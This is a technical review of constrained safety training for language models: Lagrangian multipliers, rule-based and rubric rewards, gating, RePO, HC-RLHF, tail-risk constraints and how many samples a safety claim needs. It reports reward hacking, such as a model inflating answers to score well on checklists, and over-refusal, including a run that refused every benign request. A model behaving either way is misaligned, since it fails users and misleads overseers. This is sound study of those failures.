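All these guarantees assume strict feasibility (Slater's condition), which fails in the example above when b = 2. A policy that always refuses then meets the threshold exactly, but no policy exceeds it. The dual function keeps falling towards a limit as the multiplier grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier is correct, even though an acceptable policy exists. In the last two rows, the multiplier rises to 3.20 and then 5.60 as b approaches 2.

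Wachi and colleagues bound the multiplier by (R* − R̄)/ξ, where R* is the best achievable objective, R̄ is the objective of some policy that exceeds the threshold, and ξ is that policy's margin. For b = 1, the policy of always refusing has a margin of 1 and gives a bound of 1.64, while the multiplier's true value is 0.68. As the margin shrinks to zero, the bound grows without limit.

The papers mostly assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, without checking. Liu and colleagues say that developers often know of one. As printed, their condition only requires a policy whose violation is at most some positive number, which any policy satisfies if the number is large enough. They presumably meant a negative number. Zhang and colleagues need a stronger condition for real networks, that some setting of the parameters exceeds each threshold by more than Mν.

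Wachi and colleagues argue that a strictly feasible policy is easy to obtain, because a model can refuse anything that might be unsafe. This argument is convincing for a single harmlessness threshold if the scorer rates refusals as safe enough. It fails when helpfulness also has a threshold, because strict feasibility then requires one policy that exceeds both thresholds. Whether such a policy exists is nearly the question the developer wanted to answer.

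Estimating the dual from samples could warn a developer before training that the threshold may be unreachable. If b is 2.5 in the example, even constant refusal falls short by half a point, and the dual function decreases without bound as λ grows. With real samples, a developer can average the scores of the safest sampled response to each prompt. If this average misses the threshold, no reweighting of the samples can meet it, and the estimated dual has no minimum.

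The same helpfulness and safety scores would be enough to look for a reweighting of the sampled responses that meets two thresholds at once. Finding one would show that the samples include responses the scorers rate as suitable, but not that a network can learn to give such responses on new prompts.

Failing to find one would be weaker evidence, because the policy may be able to give responses that the sample missed. A response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts has a 98.7% chance of being absent from 128 samples, yet training could make it common. Proving that the thresholds are infeasible requires a bound that also covers these unseen responses.

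The experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues constrained only safety, and neither tested a threshold known to violate strict feasibility. Their results show that a multiplier computed from samples can bring a model close to one attainable threshold, but they do not show how the calculation behaves when thresholds conflict.

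## Do rule-based rewards enforce thresholds?

Rule-based rewards score a response by checking it against written rules, such as a rule that refusals should not criticise the user. The original method uses an ordinary weighted sum, with no Lagrange multiplier and no limit on how often the model may break a rule, though people often group rule-based rewards with constrained training because rules sound like requirements. Some later methods gate the reward, so a response that fails certain checks gets no reward. This places a strict condition on each response but doesn't set a minimum for the share of responses that pass.

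### From written policies to a reward

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a second score for safety.

Two written policies define the desired behaviour. The content policy sorts requests into categories, which in the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy gives each category a response type. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, while a soft refusal also responds to the user's emotional state. The third type, compliance, applies to ordinary requests and to borderline ones, such as classifying a hateful text. The rules therefore penalise over-refusal as well as harm.

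The researchers turn these policies into a reward as follows.

1. They break the policies into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains disallowed content".
2. A grader, itself a language model, reads the prompt and response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
3. Rules for each response type combine the propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed.
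4. For each training prompt, a model writes four responses of known quality. For a hard refusal, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. The rules rank them.
5. An optimiser fits a weight for each feature so that the total reward reproduces the rankings.
6. PPO trains the language model on the total reward.

The total reward is:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

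The features φᵢ are the probabilities of the propositions and classes, and there are 18 to 23 of them, depending on the response type. If the rules rank response a above response b, the pair contributes this hinge loss:

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

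### One refusal prompt with invented scores

Suppose a user asks for malware, which calls for a hard refusal, and the reward has only three features. Their weights are +1 for refusing, −2 for judgmental language and −4 for disallowed content.

| Response | Helpful-only reward | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.35 |
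| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −1.65 |

The helpful-only reward ranks the malware first. With all weights at zero, the three pairs have losses of 1.3, 2.5 and 2.2. With the weights above, the polite refusal scores 1.3 points above the scolding one, which scores 1.7 above the malware, so all three losses are zero.

Helpfulness can still outweigh harm in this sum. The malware would outrank the polite refusal if its helpful-only reward were above 5.0.

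The ranking also doesn't determine how often the trained model writes malware. Suppose the reference model gives the polite refusal half the time and the malware half the time, and training finds the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. With the refusal scoring 3 points higher, the trained model writes malware in 4.7% of responses if β is 1, and in 18.2% if β is 2. The hinge loss is zero in both cases. Primal-dual training with a 5% limit would raise a multiplier in the second case, but here the weights are fixed before reinforcement learning starts.

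People make the adjustments instead, in a step Mu and colleagues call the outer loop. They check whether the total reward ranks the ideal response first among held-out responses and, if necessary, change the features or how the scores are combined. With the largest grader, a worse response outranked the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.52% for requests the model should answer. These are error rates for the reward function, so the researchers still have to measure how the trained model behaves.

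Changing the size of the weights moves the model along a trade-off, as in any weighted sum. The researchers compared the fitted weights with hand-set ones, which ran from +1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and with a version ten times larger. They tested these on a medium-sized model:

| Weights | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% |
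| Hand-set, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% |

The published column headings appear to be swapped for these models, so the table here uses the order that matches the paper's discussion. No row reaches 95% on both measures.

### Applying a 95% threshold to both measures

The main experiment compared three versions of a larger model. The first had only helpfulness training, the second also learned from annotators' ratings of four responses to each safety prompt, and the third used the rule-based reward. Mu and colleagues set no thresholds, but a developer might require at least 95% of responses to be free of disallowed content and at least 95% of benign requests not to be refused. The table applies this standard to three of their evaluations and includes standard errors.

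| Evaluation | Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | Helpful-only | 93.64 ± 1.3% | 98.13 ± 0.8% | No |
| Human judges | Human safety data | 100.00 ± 0.0% | 84.70 ± 2.2% | No |
| Human judges | Rule-based | 97.27 ± 0.9% | 97.01 ± 1.0% | Yes |
| Internal, automated | Helpful-only | 86.98 ± 1.6% | 97.84 ± 0.7% | No |
| Internal, automated | Human safety data | 99.04 ± 0.4% | 84.40 ± 1.8% | No |
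| Internal, automated | Rule-based | 93.95 ± 1.1% | 94.95 ± 1.0% | No |
| Public prompts, automated | Helpful-only | 69.34 ± 0.7% | 99.5 ± 0.5% | No |
| Public prompts, automated | Human safety data | 99.82 ± 0.1% | 95.5 ± 1.5% | Yes |
| Public prompts, automated | Rule-based | 96.03 ± 0.3% | 99.5 ± 0.5% | Yes |

Only the rule-based model meets both thresholds in the human evaluation, by about 2.5 and 2 standard errors. The judges were researchers on the team and didn't know which model wrote each response. On the internal evaluation, the same model misses both thresholds by at most about one standard error, so its true rates could be above or below 95%.

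The paper's summary measure is an F1 score of these two rates, which can hide a missed threshold, as in the toy example. With human judges, the rule-based model scores 97.1%. The helpful-only model scores 95.8%, although its safety rate is only 93.64%.

The internal evaluation uses new prompts and does not use the fitted weights, but it also depends on the grader that supplied the training reward. This grader was 96.87% accurate at detecting disallowed content in the hand-labelled responses. An error rate of about 3% is large when the threshold allows only 5% of responses to be unsafe.

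The mix of prompts explains much of the drop in the helpful-only model's safety rate, from 93.64% in the human evaluation to 69.34% on the public safety test. The public test used only prompts from real user conversations in WildChat that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. The human evaluation used 283 benign requests, which the model should answer, and 70 harmful ones, which it should refuse. The standard errors imply that its safety rates cover about 330 responses, so most of these must be to benign requests. The rule-based model's unsafe rate of 2.73% would then be nine responses. If all nine were replies to the 70 harmful requests, the model would have failed on 13% of those. A safety threshold over all requests can therefore be much more lenient than the same threshold over harmful ones.

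### The run that refused every benign request

The human-data model in the table was the researchers' second attempt. The first attempt produced a model that refused every benign request in the evaluation set and had a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the comparison data. They had asked annotators for varied responses but hadn't said how many should be bad refusals. Only a third of the benign prompts had a refusal ranked low, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. The reward model learned to score refusals of benign requests almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data, but the imbalance was enough to spoil the whole run. The researchers then replaced one of the worse responses to each benign prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and retrained.

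A rule-based reward avoids this failure, because the grader checks each sampled response and the reward penalises a refusal directly. A threshold on over-refusal could also have caught the problem during training, but only with a separate refusal detector, because the faulty reward model barely penalised the refusals.

The results of training with the rule-based reward also depend on the mix of prompts used for reinforcement learning. When the researchers varied the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to comply prompts, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The main runs used equal numbers of each. In the toy example with the means 2 apart, suppose every correct decision earns the same reward. Training on two harmful prompts for every benign one then lowers the best cutoff from 1 to 0.65, which gives 74.3% helpfulness and 91.1% harmlessness instead of 84.1% for both. The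 prompt ratio therefore acts as another weight, even though it isn't in the reward formula.

Larger graders reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about constant. The human-data reward model had made the model trained on it overcautious, and adding the rules to that reward model cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

### From fixed rules to rubrics

Mu and colleagues (2024) wrote one set of rules for each response type. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead uses a list of criteria specific to each prompt. A judge model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. An automatic check of a final answer is the special case with one criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions, where no such check exists.

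A long checklist gives the model more ways to make up for a serious mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this with medical advice. Before training, the researchers edited answers and measured the change in reward. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this reward wrote answers four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever", it produced 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case.

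The researchers then kept the same criteria but combined them differently. In the table, coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that were kept out of training. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites the checklist as two to five groups, each with a condition that cancels that group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

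| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

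Every alternative beat the weighted sum on both measures, but none restored appropriateness to its level before training. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the gain seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. The paper does not claim that a strict condition works better.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports better results from a strict reward, on a test of following complicated instructions. Before training, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion in 51.4% of cases. This rose to 58.1% when the model was rewarded only for meeting every criterion, 53.6% when it was rewarded for the share of criteria met, and 55.7% with an equal mixture of the two. The test also counts only responses that meet every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trained the model on exactly what the test measures.

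### Gating the reward

A gate can apply to the important criteria alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum. Across 15 benchmarks of images and text, models trained this way scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the two methods also score responses differently.

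*CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a set of pass-or-fail checks against reward hacking, so failing any check reduces the reward to zero. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) first picks the reward that is hardest to exploit and gives credit for the others only when a response satisfies that one. It argues for gating on the grounds that no fixed weight is safe in every case. Yuan and colleagues multiply helpfulness by safety in safe-completion training, which is a softer gate because a slightly unsafe answer still earns some reward.

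*AUDITPLAN* (2026) applies a gate to over-refusal. The model writes a plan that identifies any threat in the request before answering. A safe answer earns 2 points if the plan is correct and loses 0.5 if the plan is wrong, which penalises refusing without recognising the threat. According to the paper, the method has no separate safety constraint or dual variable. Oddly, an unsafe answer with a wrong plan gets 0 from this part of the reward, more than the -0.5 for a safe answer with the same plan, so the other reward terms have to correct for this.

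Gating comes closer to enforcing a threshold than adding does, because a response can no longer make up for a failed check by scoring well elsewhere. But training still maximises the average reward over many responses, so higher scores on the responses that pass can make up for more failures. Suppose one policy passes the gate 85% of the time and scores 1.0 whenever it passes, so its average reward is 0.85. Another passes 98% of the time and scores 0.8, for an average of 0.784. Training favours the first policy, even if the developer needs a pass rate of 95%. Subtracting more than about 0.51 points for each failure would favour the second policy instead, but someone has to choose that penalty, just as they would choose a weight.

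Dai and colleagues first formulated Safe RLHF with a limit that every response had to meet. A gate is also weaker than that limit, because a policy that sometimes fails the gate only loses some reward.

### The cost to the learning signal

Group-relative training learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. Suppose the reward is all-or-nothing and each response in a group of eight passes independently with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical rewards. If it is 5%, no response passes in 66% of groups, and at 1% the figure is 92%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also used groups of eight, and about two thirds of them had identical rewards when a response had to pass every checklist item to earn any reward.

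Long checklists make this worse. If a response has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it has only an 11% chance of meeting all ten. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that a 0 or 1 reward for the outcome gave no useful signal in most groups, and that rubric scores gave a denser signal. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends keeping partial credit so that rewards differ within a group.

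*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a practical case of the same problem. Making rewards for good behaviour depend on correctness stopped a model from raising its reward while its answers got worse. This worked because enough answers were at least partly correct to earn those rewards. For harder tasks, the paper recommends fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

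Developers can also soften the gate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) smooths it so that a response with a near-zero score on an essential measure still gets a small reward, which makes training more stable. But a softer gate also allows a failing response to recover some of the lost reward.

The signal weakens again when nearly all responses pass. At a pass rate of 95%, 66% of groups of eight contain no failure. If the gate multiplies a graded score, those groups can still help improve the model's answers, but they carry no information about how to avoid the remaining failures. Yu and colleagues addressed this by keeping only questions on which at least one of eight trial responses got no credit on an essential criterion. In one dataset, that left 9,551 of 38,870 questions. Filtering concentrates training on the failures, but it also changes the mix of prompts,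 so the pass rate during training no longer estimates the rate a developer would compare with a threshold.

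## Does a threshold met on average hold for individual requests?

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still answer some dangerous requests every time. Safe RLHF sets this kind of limit on average cost, its measure of harm.

### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose half of all requests are ordinary and half are dangerous, and the average cost must be at most zero. The model has two ways to answer each kind of request, with these invented scores:

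| Request | Answer | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain | 2.0 | −4 |
| Ordinary | With added warnings | 1.8 | −10 |
| Dangerous | Full | 3.0 | 5 |
| Dangerous | Refusal | 0.0 | −3 |

If the model answers ordinary requests plainly and dangerous ones in full, its average cost is 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The remedy that loses the least reward is to add warnings to one in six of the ordinary answers. The average cost is then zero and the average reward is 2.48, but the model still answers every dangerous request in full. If it refused the dangerous requests instead, the average reward would be 1.0.

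The best policy under the constraint therefore offsets the harm without reducing it. Warnings lower reward by 0.03 points for each point of cost they remove, compared with 0.375 for refusals, so using a single multiplier for all prompts favours warnings. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation and note that it can make some responses too restrictive while others remain unsafe.

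A limit on every response would rule out this offsetting. Such a limit is hard to enforce in training because the cost of every possible response must stay below zero, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains.

Lagrangian methods can also limit the share of harmful responses instead of the average cost. This share is itself an average, of a score that is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, so very low costs on some responses can't offset high costs on others. Han's 10% ceilings worked much like this. But a 1% limit still allows a model to give harmful answers every time to a particular 1% of requests.

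### Penalising each violation

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO) replaces the average of the cost C with the average of max(C, 0), and requires it to be zero:

maximise E[R] − β · KL subject to E[max(C, 0)] = 0

A safe response adds nothing to this average, however low its cost. In the example, fully answering the dangerous requests gives an average of 2.5, regardless of how the model responds to the ordinary ones.

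At each training step, the algorithm splits the batch according to the cost model's scores. For safe responses it raises only the reward. For unsafe ones it uses Safe RLHF's mixture of reward and cost, (R − λC)/(1 + λ). The penalty λ grows in proportion to the batch average of max(C, 0), up to a cap, and never falls.

No finite penalty is certain to be large enough. The average of max(C, 0) can't be negative, so no policy can get below the limit of zero, and strict feasibility fails. A language model also gives every possible text some probability unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens, so the average can't reach exactly zero if the cost model rates any text unsafe. If training lasts long enough, λ reaches its cap, and RePO then trains with a fixed penalty. Under that penalty, one violation of size 10 counts as much as ten of size 1, and a large enough reward can outweigh either.

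Peng and colleagues compared RePO with the published Safe RLHF and SACPO models, all trained from Alpaca-7B. The Beaver-v1 cost model scored responses to the Safe RLHF test prompts. GPT-4o judged responses to 100 of those prompts and to four other prompt sets, including one on everyday physical safety.

| Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4o, same test set | Safe, GPT-4o, physical safety |
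|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.24 | 43.99% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 69.0% | 33.0% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 94.0% | 49.0% |

The Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.5, yet the cost model still rated 9.4% of its responses unsafe. When Safe RLHF started from Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92 and 23.3% of responses were rated unsafe. RePO reduced these unsafe shares to 3.9% and 8.5%, respectively. It also slightly raised the average reward for both models, but none of the tests measured over-refusal.

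In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit because its safe responses offset the unsafe ones, which made up nearly half the total. At the end of training with the average constraint, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few with RePO.

RePO's improvement over Safe RLHF may come partly from differences in the two methods' settings, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate for the policy was 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. RePO also multiplied the reward by 0.05, which makes harm count for more, and the published settings list no such scaling for Safe RLHF.

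### A safety test that can return no model

RePO gives no guarantee about the finished model. High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF) keeps the limit on average cost but adds a test before release. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for this test and train on the rest with a tightened limit:

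mean(C) + K · sd(C) ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit on average cost and sd(C) is the standard deviation of the costs. The factor K is 4t/√B + 2t/√n, where B is the batch size, n is the number of held-out prompts, and each t comes from Student's t-distribution for the corresponding sample size. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra margin makes the model more likely to pass the test and allows for repeated evaluation on the training prompts, which makes a model look safer than it is.

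The algorithm then scores the trained model's responses to the held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

mean(C) + t · sd(C)/√n

If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". A model whose true average is above τ can pass only if the bound falls below that average, which happens with probability at most δ, a value the developer chooses. The guarantee assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

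Suppose the limit is zero, δ is 10%, and 1,000 held-out responses have an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 8. The bound is 0.02, which is above the limit, so the algorithm returns no model even though the measured average meets the limit. With 4,000 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be −0.14 and the model would pass.

When the algorithm returns no model, the test therefore did not provide enough evidence that the candidate's average is within the limit. The candidate may break the limit, or it may meet it by too small a margin for a test of this size to confirm. In either case, the limit may still be feasible, because the algorithm tested only one candidate and another training run could produce a model that passes.

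Chittepu and colleagues treat returning no model as a safe outcome and leave the next step to the developer. The developer might go back to the base model, which may be less safe than the rejected one. An algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee, so a developer needs to know how often good models pass.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, using a δ of 10%, every candidate passed and none was unsafe on a larger held-out set. If the trials were independent, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But the trials reused data through resampling, so they were not fully independent. Because no candidate failed, the trials also don't show whether the test catches unsafe models.

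Another experiment compared HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF at five limits on Llama-3.2-3B, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF trains against a stricter limit than the one it has to meet, so a developer might get a similar result from Safe RLHF by lowering its threshold.

The guarantee also covers only the average cost, so safe responses can offset harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF used to make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses. An average below zero under their model therefore does not imply that a typical response is safe.

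### Limits on the worst responses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the most harmful 10% of responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximises average reward over the worst fraction. CVaR can also serve as a constraint. If the worst 10% of responses have an average harm score of at most zero, no more than 10% of all responses can have a score above zero. A chance constraint limits that share directly, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies one to fine-tuning.

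Training on the worst responses requires examples of them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that RLHF usually samples from the model itself, which may rarely produce bad outputs. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, 88% of batches of 128 responses contain none. The paper's method samples bad outputs more often, so the model gets more updates from them.

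Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Their method is called risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD). Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of the trained model's responses do not exceed, and let Q_ref(q) be the same for the reference model. The trained model's costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if Q(q) is at most Q_ref(q) for every q. RAD replaces this condition with one that a Lagrange multiplier can enforce:

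∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w(q) set how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights include all responses, while the CVaR weights used in the experiments include only the worst 10%.

This condition includes improvements but ignores deteriorations, so some offsetting is still possible. Suppose half the reference model's responses have a cost of −5 and half a cost of 5. After training, 90% have a cost of −20 and 10% a cost of 30. With equal weights the integral is 17.5, well above the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst tenth of responses are far more harmful. With CVaR weights the integral would be zero, and this policy would fail the condition. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the integral alone does not prove dominance, but they expect the deteriorations to shrink towards zero as training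 converges.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several sets of weights and three random seeds. The table also gives results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training | Safe, cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
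| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the improvement seems to come from giving more weight to the worst responses rather than from comparing distributions. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a much lower cost among its worst responses. A developer worried about rare, severe harm would therefore have chosen the wrong model by comparing averages. The CVaR version also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness, as scored by the reward model.

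RAD measures improvement over a reference model, and 45% of that model's responses were unsafe here, so a developer who needs an absolute limit still has to test for it separately. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a later paper with the same lead author, goes back to limiting average cost.

### How many samples a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful. A model with a harmful rate of exactly 1% gives n safe responses in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. The developer therefore needs 299 independent samples with no violations. Sampling ten prompts about 30 times each would not be enough, because the results would mostly reflect those ten prompts.

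A larger test can allow a few violations and still support the same claim. The last two columns give the chance that a model passes if its true harmful rate is well below the limit.

| Violations allowed | Samples needed | Pass rate if 0.5% are harmful | Pass rate if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

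The smallest test fails 78% of models whose rate of harmful responses is half the limit. As with HC-RLHF, a failed test is weak evidence that the model exceeds the limit.

With several thresholds, whether a correction for multiple testing is needed depends on the claim. None is needed if the developer accepts a model only when it passes every test. A model that breaks any limit would have to pass the test for that limit, so it has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. However, good models often fail under this rule. With 14 harm categories, a model with a harmful rate of 0.1% in each would pass all 14 tests of 299 samples only 1.5% of the time.

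A correction is necessary if the developer reports which of the 14 limits the model meets. Without one, if every true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of at least one false claim would be about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the tests, which raises the requirement to 561 clean samples per category, or 7,854 in total. The same problem arises when a developer tests several checkpoints and keeps one that passes. If 20 checkpoints all have a harmful rate of 1% and each is tested on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

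### Separate limits for each kind of harm

A single limit also lets good results in one category offset bad results in another. Across all five sets of prompts, GPT-4o judged 72.0% of the RePO model's responses safe. The model would meet a 70% threshold overall but miss it on three of the five sets. The share judged safe ranged from 49.0% on physical safety to 94.0% on the Safe RLHF test prompts.

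Separate thresholds prevent this but leave fewer acceptable policies, because a policy can meet an 80% threshold overall without meeting it in every category. Suppose the toy model from earlier sections receives equal numbers of blatant and subtle harmful requests, with suspicion scores following N(3,1) and N(1.5,1). If it must refuse 80% of harmful requests overall, it can answer up to 87.7% of benign ones, but it then refuses only 63% of the subtle requests. If it must refuse 80% in each category, it can answer at most 74.5% of benign requests, so it can no longer meet an 80% helpfulness threshold.

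### When the cost model is wrong

All these methods use a learned cost model during training, so a policy can satisfy the measured constraint and still break the intended one. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the cost model rated 90.58% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 81% safe on a sample of the same prompts. For SACPO the figures were 80.72% and 69%. With only 100 responses in each sample, each of these gaps is about 2.5 standard errors. For RePO the gap was 2 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o can also be wrong, so the gaps don't measure the cost model's error against human judgement.

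The cost model's errors matter more after training, because training removes the harmful responses that the cost model detects and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose 10% of a language model's responses are harmful and the cost model detects 85% of them. If training replaces every detected response with a safe one, 1.5% of responses are still harmful, but the cost model rates those as safe. The language model then exceeds a 1% limit on harmful responses, and scoring more samples with the same cost model would not reveal it.

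Safe RLHF's cost model can also rate safe responses as unsafe. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) give examples of refusals that it rated as unsafe, including one that warned that social engineering was dangerous and unethical. They attribute such errors partly to the model's sensitivity to keywords, which would also let through harmful answers that avoid those words.

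Their other explanation is that the rankings outweigh the safety labels. Among k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to rank but only k labels, so a safe response could get a positive cost because others are safer. This does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every pair contributes two label terms along with its ranking term. If each response's score could be set independently and the rankings agreed with the labels, that loss would always push a safe response's positive cost down. Keyword sensitivity, noisy labels and poor generalisation are more plausible causes.

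As a remedy, Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier only on safe and unsafe labels, and report that it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Using different data, Dai and colleagues had earlier found that a classifier's raw output worked much less well as a cost than their combined model. The new labels also count anything with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, which could encourage over-refusal. The classifier's error rate of about 8% is still too high to verify a 1% limit.

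Pandit and colleagues limit only the average harmfulness of responses, because they expect that limiting each one would make training brittle. Their penalty applies only when the average exceeds the limit, so safe responses can offset harmful ones.

A developer can use the learned cost model for training and have people label fresh responses for the final test. This prevents the policy from passing by exploiting the cost model's errors, but human labels are noisy too. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of safe responses as harmful, even a perfectly safe model has only a 5% chance of having 299 responses in a row labeled safe.

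## Do trained models meet helpfulness and harmlessness thresholds together?

A test of whether a model meets both thresholds has to score the same finished model on both, ideally with someone other than its developer doing the scoring. Two later papers come close to this by comparing Safe RLHF with several competing methods on the same prompts. But both papers also proposed a new method, so the researchers had less reason to tune the older ones well.

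### Safe RLHF and its rivals on the same prompts

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on three base models. The paper's method trains one model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, subtracts the second model's parameters from the first's, and adds the difference (a preference vector) to the base model. It does the same for harmlessness. Of the other four methods, only Safe RLHF has a threshold. Reward Soup trains one model per reward with PPO and merges them. BFPO is a form of DPO that ranks responses on both qualities at once. DPO-safe-first uses the helpfulness labels only when both responses are safe.

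The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns are average scores from Safe RLHF's unified reward and cost models, with the sign of the cost reversed so that positive scores are on the safe side. The last column is the share of benign factual questions that the model refused to answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, cost model | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, GPT-4o | Benign questions refused |
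|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |

The safer methods also refused more benign questions. If a developer had required an average on the safe side of zero and at most 10% refusals, none of the five methods would have met both requirements, although preference vectors missed by only 0.1 points.

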